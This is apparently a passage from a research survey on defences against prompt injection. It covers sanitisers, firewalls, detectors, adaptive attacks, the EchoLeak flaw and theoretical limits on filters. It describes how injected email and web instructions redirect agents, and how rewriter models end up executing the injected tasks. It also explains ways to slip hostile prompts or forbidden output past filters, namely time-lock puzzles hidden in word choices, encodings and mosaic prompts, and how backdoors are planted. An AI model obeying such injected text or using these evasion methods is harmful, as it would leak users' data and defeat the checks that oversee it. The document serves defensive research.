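The team trained CommandSans* after the study, partly to resist disguised spellings, and it reduced the attack success rate to 1.69%. They write that it stopped all the successful attacks that used disguised spellings, but 1.69% is about six emails, and they describe only one that used a different method. The attackers also could not revise their emails against the new version. The result therefore does not measure how well this or other sanitisers resist stronger adaptive attacks.

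### Taggers that look inside a language model

Some taggers use a language model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each token affects the processing of another. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure the attention that the agent's own model gives each token of the email while it writes a response. A small classifier uses these measurements to estimate whether each token belongs to an injected instruction. The method averages the estimates over neighbouring tokens to smooth out isolated mistakes, then deletes the tokens that still look suspicious. It requires access to the model's internals, which many companies that rent a model over the internet don't have.

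*PISanitizer* (2025) tells its cleaning model to do whatever the text says, in order to expose any injected instructions. This uses the same weakness that undermined the GPT-4 labeller, but it is safe only if the cleaning model has no tools that could do harm.

### Rewriting the email

A rewriter is a language model that produces a new copy of the email without the attack. It must identify the parts to remove and reproduce everything else correctly. If it copies £480 as £840, the agent cannot detect the error.

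*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to return harmless text unchanged and leave out injected instructions. In early experiments, it sometimes deleted an injection and then invented the rest of the text instead of copying it. The developers added training examples that end abruptly, to teach the model that it doesn't have to complete them.

Other rewriters use an ordinary model with a careful prompt. *CausalArmor* (2026) gives its rewriter the user's original request and instructs it to keep only facts relevant to it. *INFUSE* (2026) instructs its rewriter to produce neutral, factual text but preserve code, file paths and numbers exactly. If Maria asked for a summary of the delivery, the *CausalArmor* rewriter might drop the sentence about parking, or keep it because the van is part of the delivery.

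A rewriter uses a model that can follow instructions, so the attack may work on the rewriter. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested paraphrasing as a defence and found that the attack rarely succeeded against the main model. But when they inspected the outputs, they found that in 82.7% of cases the instruction had disappeared because the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected task itself. In Maria's case, a rewriter without tools couldn't forward any invoices, but it might pass on a false report that it had done so instead of the delivery details.

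### Removing sentences that don't fit the task

Datta and colleagues designed SONAR to take the user's request into account when cleaning text, without using a model that can follow instructions. It uses a natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that one implies the other (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs only these three numbers, so text in an email can make them inaccurate but can't make the model do anything else.

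For each sentence Sᵢ in the email and the user's request I, SONAR computes

aᵢ = P(I entails Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

A fact such as the price neither follows from a request for a summary nor contradicts it, so both numbers should be near zero. Datta and colleagues expect an instruction that tries to replace the request to have a negative a and a high c. SONAR combines them into a suspicion score:

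qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

Here z(x) is the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds its average over the email. Comparing each sentence with its neighbours lets SONAR adjust to different kinds of text. These are invented numbers for Maria's email:

| Sentence | a | c | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Delivery time | 0.00 | 0.02 | −1.15 |
| 2. Form to sign | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.53 |
| 3. Price | 0.00 | 0.02 | −1.15 |
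| 4. Hidden instruction | −0.80 | 0.70 | 3.97 |
| 5. Parking space | 0.00 | 0.02 | −1.15 |

SONAR treats a sentence as a "seed" if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average q. Here the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 3 and only sentence 4 exceeds it. SONAR then removes the seed, any adjacent sentences that also conflict with the request, and nearby sentences closely related in meaning to the seed. It removes these surrounding sentences because an attack can span several sentences. When Datta and colleagues removed only the seeds, one kind of attack succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 1.4% with the full method.

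However, SONAR also adds a seed wherever the inference model classifies a sentence as a command, as it probably would sentence 2. It then removes everything between the first and last seeds, so Maria would lose both the form's deadline and the price, which lies between the two seeds. CommandSans should keep both, because it distinguishes a command to Maria from a command to her assistant.

SONAR reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for all four kinds of attack on AlpacaFarm, a set of requests with short accompanying texts, when the main model was Llama 3 8B. It took about 0.04 seconds on a clean text, compared with almost 0.6 seconds for DataFilter. Like CommandSans, it did worse on code. The attack success rate on BIPIA's code tasks was 15%, the lowest for any defence tested, but the model preserved the user's task only 45% of the time.

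SONAR always removes at least one sentence from a text of two or more, even if the text is clean. In Datta and colleagues' tests, the clean texts averaged 2.2 sentences, so losing one often meant losing about half the text. They call the effect negligible because the share of clean cases in which the model preserved the user's task fell by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. But that measure doesn't cover whether the answer is factually correct, so a summary of Maria's email that left out the price could still count as a success.

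They also report that changing the threshold for seeds made no difference, and take this as evidence that attacks stand out clearly. Short texts may partly explain the result, because with three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so SONAR picks the most suspicious sentence instead.

### When the instructions are the data

A recipe consists mostly of instructions. CommandSans should keep them because they address a human cook, but SONAR could treat each step as a command. DataFilter's prompt contains an instruction to remove imperative sentences. Following it literally would leave little more than the list of ingredients.

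Some files cause the opposite problem for CommandSans because they are written for an AI. Software projects often include a file, such as CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how to work on the project. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 18.4% of the files it studied contained instructions about deploying and operating the software. A sanitiser that removed every instruction to an AI would delete most of such a file. The developer could exempt these files from cleaning, but then anyone who could edit them could also instruct the agent.

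In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents and sanitisers can tell useful instructions from irrelevant ones. They removed a necessary piece of information from each of 89 computing task requests and put it in a file or message that the agent would probably read, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database. The useful text explained what was wrong with the database and how many records to expect, while the unrelated instruction was to save the version number of the operating system's kernel.

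They then tested six defences against prompt injection. On an agent using GPT-5.4 mini, a sanitiser called SIC reduced the share of unrelated instructions the agent carried out from 65% to 3%. But SIC also removed useful information, so the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 36% to 1%. Another defence, Task Shield, reduced the share of unrelated instructions carried out to 7% and kept task completion at 33%. Task Shield relies on the agent's own model to judge what is relevant, and it worked less well with two other models.

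Without any defence, GPT-5.5 carried out the unrelated instructions it saw 73% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 6%. Claude still completed 77% of the tasks it was known to be capable of and for which it saw the useful information, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. Some models can therefore distinguish useful information from unrelated instructions much better than the sanitisers did. However, the unrelated instructions were harmless and were not designed to deceive the agent.

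AlignSentinel tries to distinguish instructions that serve the user's task from those that conflict with it. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and receives a helpful instruction to simplify long sentences. Their detector measures the attention between the tool's reply and the user's request, then classifies the reply as supporting the request, conflicting with it or containing no instruction. It made almost no mistakes in separating conflicting replies from the rest on their own test set, but GPT-4o wrote that test set, and real emails may be less clear.

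Knowing the user's request helps less when the request is vague. If Maria tells her agent to deal with everything in the supplier's email, her request covers all the instructions in it: signing the form, finding a parking space and forwarding the invoices. To reject only the instruction to forward the invoices, a sanitiser would have to know what Maria is willing to do for this supplier, and neither her request nor the email contains that information.

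## Do prompt sanitisers hold when the attacker adapts?

Most sanitisers that clean emails and other tool results have been tested only against fixed lists of attacks, and a very simple defence can score almost perfectly on some of those lists. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Indirect Prompt Injections* with two defences they call firewalls, each a language model with a written prompt and no special training.

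The input firewall checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private data that the task doesn't need. If Maria's agent included her bank details when asking the furniture supplier for a new delivery time, this firewall should delete them. The output firewall receives each tool result along with the user's request, and rewrites the result.

The table shows the results for the output firewall on four public benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

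| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, output firewall | Utility without attack, no defence | Utility without attack, output firewall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

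Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but Agent Security Bench is a clear exception. They explain that this benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the agent uses a tool the attacker supplied, even if the tool is harmless.

Adding the input firewall on AgentDojo reduced utility further, to 58%, because it also deleted information that the tasks needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that failed more often with the output firewall, and traced two of those failures to useful text that it had removed. They also report that the output firewall produced no false positives, so a perfect score on that measure doesn't guarantee that all useful text gets through.

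### Why the benchmarks were easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too weak to separate good defences from mediocre ones. Agent Security Bench gives the agent the attacker's tools at every step, whether or not the agent selected them. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defence fell from 74% to 9%, which is lower than the 16% success rate with the firewall on the original version.

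In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack. In another task, an agent fails if it sends the right message plus an extra one. Correcting such problems raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

The attacks were also weak, because many used fixed tags or phrases that a language model easily recognises. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, in three stages. They first used an existing attack, then seven new templates that rely on deception, and finally a language model that had information about the defence and could revise each attack up to ten times. The table shows the share of cases where an attack had succeeded by the end of each stage. PromptArmor is another defence that uses a language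 model to find and delete injections.

| Defence | Existing attack | With new templates | With adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Output firewall | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

Most of the damage to PromptArmor, and over a third of the damage to the firewall, came from attack templates that nobody revised during the test. A test with a fixed list of attacks can therefore mislead simply because the attacks are poor. The firewall did much better than PromptArmor, but an attacker who beats it in three cases out of ten would still be a serious threat to an agent that can forward invoices. Bhagwatkar and colleagues nonetheless regard the firewall as strongly robust.

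### How much adaptation adds

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, including filters, warnings in the prompt and special training for the agent's model. It records the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

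The two averages come from different sets of cases, though. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take much more computation, ran on 40 that He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If a fixed attack succeeded in 84 of the 420 cases (20%), and 20 of those successes were among the 40 vulnerable cases, its success rate on the subset would be 50% without any adaptation. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. A rate of 50% on 40 cases also has a margin of error of about 15 points.

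In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li made a fairer comparison by using the same 21 scenarios, attackers and targets throughout. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first attempt counted, and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds to respond to the target's behaviour. The targets were language models, so adaptation could help more or less against a sanitiser.

He et al. argue that many defences fail because they depend on whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how the text looks without changing its purpose. They instead trained the agent's model to check that each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time with one model and 3.75% with the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those rates correspond to 7 and 9 successes out of 240, so the evidence is promising but limited.

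Larger efforts to break defences have had more success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get around a model's safety rules). Attack success rose from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to a later summary in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Kurakin and colleagues used a group of cooperating AI agents to attack seven models, with the models' outside defences switched off where possible. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attackers had 150 queries but only 66% when they had 320.

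### A filter that keeps relevant text

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a sanitiser for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question rather than looking for attacks, on the assumption that an injected instruction will usually be about something else.

MINE divides the documents into passages of at least 50 characters. A public model then converts the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. MINE looks for a set of passages with a high value of

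−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 × v

where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, and v measures how far the passages are from that average. The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the passages.

Suppose a set of relevant passages has s = 0.9 and v = 0.1. Its value is 0.83 − 0.04 = 0.79. If adding an instruction to write a shoe advertisement lowers s to 0.6 and raises v to 0.4, the value falls to 0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06, so MINE should leave the instruction out. Testing every set would take too long, so MINE gives each passage a weight and adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps. It then keeps the 5 passages with the highest weights if the documents are short, or 40 if they are long.

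Phan and colleagues tested MINE with Llama-3.1-70B answering 694 questions, each with a short text and a long version of about 4,000 words. The table compares the average result for five kinds of fixed attack with the result for an attacker who knew MINE's algorithm and all its settings.

| Text | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, informed | Correct answers, fixed | Correct answers, informed |
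| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.55% | 4.76% | 91.9% | 85.5% |
| Long | 0.43% | 23.20% | 89.3% | 65.1% |

An attacker can also imitate relevance by writing hostile text on the subject of the question. The long texts were probably easier to attack because a hostile passage only had to be among the 40 most relevant, not the top 5. Testing only fixed attacks would have hidden this weakness, since MINE did slightly better against them on long texts than on short ones.

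MINE still has advantages. On short texts without an attack, it lowered the share of correct answers only from 92.5% to 92.2%. Developers can also use it without first collecting examples of attacks. But Phan and colleagues warn that it may not divide code and tables into suitable passages, and CommandSans and SONAR did badly on code.

### Attacks collected from real web pages

Researchers invented most of the attacks in the usual benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected most of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* from web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the wording of each attack, rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy, and made a matching page without the attack. Of the 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain attacks from real websites.

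The way the researchers collected the pages shows how common false alarms can be. They began with about 1.09 million different pages that a classifier or a list of keyword patterns had flagged. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept only the 5.3% of pages that received at least four of six votes for an attack. The keyword patterns supplied nearly half of the original pages and may have caused most of the false alarms. But even if the classifier had flagged every page they kept, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct by this standard.

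Chen and colleagues then tested 16 models as detectors and trained a small one of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. The next table shows results for HTML pages. Half of the test pages contained attacks, so we can calculate approximate recall from the reported accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
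| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

If errors on different pages are independent, an agent that reads ten clean pages has a 21% chance of avoiding a false alarm with GPT-6 Astra as its detector, and an 87% chance with BrowseSafe-Guard. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, probably benefited from training on other pages in the same collection. Its false positive rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

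A separate detector could still be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent, because a model may follow an attack during a task that it would recognise if asked to classify the page. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and separately had each model classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction during a task, it labelled the page as an attack in the classification test.

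They also tested how much attackers could gain by revising the collected attacks. The original wording succeeded in 0.5–4.0% of 1,024 tasks against seven agents without a detector. An automated attacker then received feedback after each failure and had up to 64 attempts per task. It succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and in 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. The original attacks are realistic examples of what is already on the web, but testing with them reveals little about what an attacker could do to a chosen target.

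### Pop-ups with ordinary wording

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that leave very little suspicious text for a sanitiser to find. Their 360 web pages contain pop-ups with ordinary messages, such as a request to sign in again, but the buttons lead to harmful destinations. Half the pages are for agents that see only screenshots, and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

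After up to ten rounds of adaptation, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Averaging the reported attack success rates for those pages gives 78% for the screenshot-only agents and 81% for the others, so adaptation added only 11 to 14 points. All the agents used the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against it about 90% of the time, and a stronger model might have resisted more of them.

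The change was much larger than average for SnapGuard, a detector that measures the visual complexity of a screenshot and looks for certain phrases. Attack success against it rose from 24% to 78% for the screenshot-only agents, and from 16% to 81% for the agents that also received page elements. Zhang and colleagues found that SnapGuard's complexity check triggered nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages. For the agents that also received page elements, most of these alarms were caused by plain borders in the screenshots. SnapGuard's good result on the fixed pages was therefore partly due to how the pages happened to look.

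### EchoLeak

Adaptive attacks are also a problem for products in use. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak company data, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and other protections. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

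A single case can't show how often the classifier failed. But unlike people who build a fixed benchmark, Aim Security's researchers could study one product and keep working until an attack passed all of its defences, and a criminal could do the same.

### What a sound test reports

To judge a test of a defence, a reader needs to know what the attackers knew about the defence, what they saw after each attempt and how capable they were. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack on an image defence may fail only because it was badly designed. The attacker's skill matters for prompt injection too. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries. When they used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, resistance fell to 87%. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many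 different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses.

A success rate means little without the query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker gets. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts and has a 1% chance on each would succeed at least once in 64 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Real attempts are not independent, but a rate per attempt can still look much safer than a rate per target. The 2.82% success rate in the human attacks on CommandSans is therefore not comparable with the 31–95% in *BrowseSafe++*, because the first is a share of submissions and the second is the share of tasks in which any of up to 64 attempts succeeded.

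Tests also need to measure false positives on the ordinary traffic the system will receive, including harmless items that resemble attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran their detectors on clean pages and pages with cookie banners and got no false alarms. They then retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages, which cut the success rate of those attacks from about 90% to zero. But when they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained detector flagged 39% of them for the screenshot-only agents and 77% for the others, compared with about 1% before retraining, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

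Evaluations must report utility with and without attacks alongside the attack success rate, because a system that does no useful work can also have a low attack success rate. In Phan and colleagues' test of the attack designed to beat MINE, a rival detector called INDIRECT-PIA reduced attack success to 0% on both short and long texts, but the model then correctly answered only 6% of the questions about short texts and 23% of those about long ones.

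## Is there a limit that no filter can pass?

A filter that fails a test may just be a bad filter, so some researchers have asked whether hostile items must get past every filter of a given kind, however well designed. Their answers depend on assumptions about the attacker, the filter and the model. If a developer can make those assumptions false, the limit often no longer applies.

### A backdoor can be an ordinary feature of the data

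Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs:

| | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a hat | 20 | 0 |
| Without a hat | 480 | 500 |

A filter that works only from the files cannot always tell honest data from poisoned data. For example, a training set might contain 20 correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats. An owner who likes to photograph a cat in hats may have taken them, or an attacker may have pasted the hats onto ordinary cat photographs so that the trained model would classify a dog in a hat as a cat. The files could be identical in both cases, so the filter must give the same answer, and it will either discard the honest photographs or keep the poisoned ones.

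Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, support this argument with examples, not a formal theorem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". They also found a trigger in the unaltered dataset that nobody had planted but an attacker can still use. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a network classify that picture as a tennis ball.

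A defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Spectral signatures, for example, relies on poisoned images having unusual features inside the network. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, for instance by using a hat as the trigger against a defence that looks for a small one.

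Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how well models do, on average, on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. A planted trigger should be strong because a small number of examples has to change what the model does. If some natural feature is even stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should single out the planted one.

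For each of eight tests, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate which images supported the strongest feature. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one test, and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to at least 83% in every test. Accuracy on clean images fell by two or three points.

The method failed at first in one of the eight. Networks trained on half of the data had already learned the backdoor so well that more poisoned images made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem. But the researchers found the cause by looking at images they knew were poisoned, and a real developer would not know which those were.

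### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Adversarial examples are easier to analyse because researchers usually assume a limit, ε, on how far the attacker can change an image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a change to an image is closely linked to working out what the image originally showed, although detection sounds easier. Given a detector that withstands changes of size ε, one can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2.

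To withstand such changes, a detector must label the original image correctly, and must either reject or correctly label every image within a distance ε of it. The classifier then works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the image it receives. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that one.

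Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog by at most ε/2. The detector accepts the original photograph, which is within ε/2 of the altered one, so the search is certain to find an image that the detector accepts. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the altered photograph and therefore within ε of the original. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to the original, so it must label the image "dog".

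Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The search would take far too long to run on a real neural network, but the theorem is still useful for checking claims. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, its designers have either made an unrecognised breakthrough or tested it against weak attacks.

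Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. The reported ImageNet results for feature squeezing, another of the detectors, implied 67% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 54%.

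He attributes these implausible figures mainly to tests without adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), an earlier survey of ten detectors, found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In another case, researchers claimed to detect changes of up to 8.9 to handwritten digits, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector should reject.

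Detection is still possible under this theorem. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, so a detector may be able to withstand changes about twice as large as a classifier can. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier he found had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. The theorem is useful only where a limit on distance describes the attack, so it has little bearing on prompt injection, where an attacker can write a new sentence of any length.

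### Text does not always reveal what it will do

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by its meaning. They focus mostly on users who try to get harmful text out of a model, but some of their arguments also apply to the model's input.

Text can contain a computer program, and Rice's theorem (1953) limits what any filter can determine about programs in general. For example, no filter can always determine whether a program will ever delete a user's files. Someone could take any harmless calculation and add a line that deletes the files when it finishes. To judge this program, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about a program's behaviour, except those with the same answer for all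 programs.

Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Even for a machine with unlimited memory, the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still block every program it cannot verify, but it will then block more harmless programs. SQLCheck avoids the problem because it checks only the structure of a query and does not have to predict what a program will do.

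The paper's next argument does apply to texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to encode its answer using a code the user can reverse. For any forbidden sentence and any innocent one of limited length, some code turns the forbidden sentence into the innocent one. If a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, a filter that reads only the output must therefore allow everything or nothing. Even if the filter allows only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the user can have the model spell out the forbidden text one bit at a time.

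This proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately and that nothing blocks the user's request. It does not cover a filter that reads both the request and the output, although such a filter may have to work out what a program in the request will do.

A user can also build something forbidden from pieces that are each permitted, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A user could request several ordinary functions in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. No single answer breaks the rules, so a filter that checks each one separately would allow them all.

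However, the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. For instance, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a model that supplies letters is no help to somebody who doesn't already know the text. Hostile input can also be split into pieces. Two emails might each pass a filter that reads them separately, but form an instruction when an agent reads both.

### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

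Developers usually want a filter to need much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can exploit this difference to get hostile prompts past any such filter.

They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to find the remainder when

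r^(2^t)

is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the best known way is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding more computers does not help.

The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. In a toy version with n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to get the answer, 16. The maker can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker's work would hardly increase.

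The attacker encrypts a hostile instruction, using the answer to the puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in ordinary text. A program that generates text makes many random choices, such as between "van" and "lorry" or "arrive" and "come". The attacker uses the encrypted bits to make these choices. Because the bits look random, the text looks like anything else the program might write.

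The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't reliably tell the hostile text from innocent text.

The proof assumes that nobody can solve such puzzles quickly, which cryptographers generally believe. It also requires a model that decodes its prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses that once looked contrived have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used one to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial programs. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, especially for a firm that uses a model from a supplier it does not trust. But somebody would have to build the decoder into the model, or the model would have to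 learn it in training, and the theorem gives no reason to think that Maria's email agent has one.

Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, giving the filter more time than the model does not help in practice, because the filter would still have to break the encryption. A filter that rewrites prompts is harder to beat, since changing the words can destroy the hidden bits. Their proof for such filters covers only edits that would leave a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in text) intact, so it might not apply to a sanitiser that paraphrased everything.

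The conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is broader than the proof, which shows only that such filters fail for some models.

### From the worst case to real attacks

A theorem that every filter misses some hostile item applies both to a filter that misses half of all attacks and to one that misses one in a billion. None of these results gives a failure rate for a real system, so developers still have to measure how often attacks succeed. Adaptive attackers make the worst case more relevant because they search for it, but they can't find a successful attack just by knowing that one exists.

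The theorems also don't rule out that filters make attacks harder. In the attack that uses only "yes" and "no", a text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 requests, which the company running the model might well notice. Time-lock puzzles are cumbersome too. If n is 2,048 bits long, a common size in cryptography, then r is about as long, and an attacker who can hide one bit per word would need around 2,000 words for r alone.

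Some of the limits disappear if the developer has more computation or information. A filter can solve the time-lock puzzle if it is allowed to run for as long as the model, though this might double the computation each request needs. A trustworthy record of who took the 20 photographs of cats in hats would show whether they were added in good faith.

Examples of an attack can also help a defender. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker could plant a backdoor whose trigger rule nobody else could work out, even from many examples. Digital signatures work this way, since anyone can collect them but only the holder of the secret key can make new ones.

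Kaneko proved that this is impossible if information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from 500 labelled examples, a developer with 500 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the developer's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

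The developer needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples with the trigger. Somebody who has not noticed the attack is unlikely to have examples with the trigger, so the result does not solve the problem of the cats in hats. It concerns working out the rule after an attack has been discovered, not detecting the attack.

Kaneko's proof also does not cover an attacker who controls the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how such an attacker can make a model with a backdoor look exactly like an honestly trained one. Even checking that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure may not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker can manipulate the random numbers the procedure uses.

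### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may still be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program for addition and subtraction. The program keeps only the last two digits of each answer and wrongly answers a random 15% of questions, including 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The program returns 77 and 73 (−27 becomes 73 when numbers wrap around at 100). The user then asks for 77 + 73. The 57 cancels out, so the program returns 50, the correct answer to 20 + 30, without ever receiving that question.

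Each of the three steps has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with 101 random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time.

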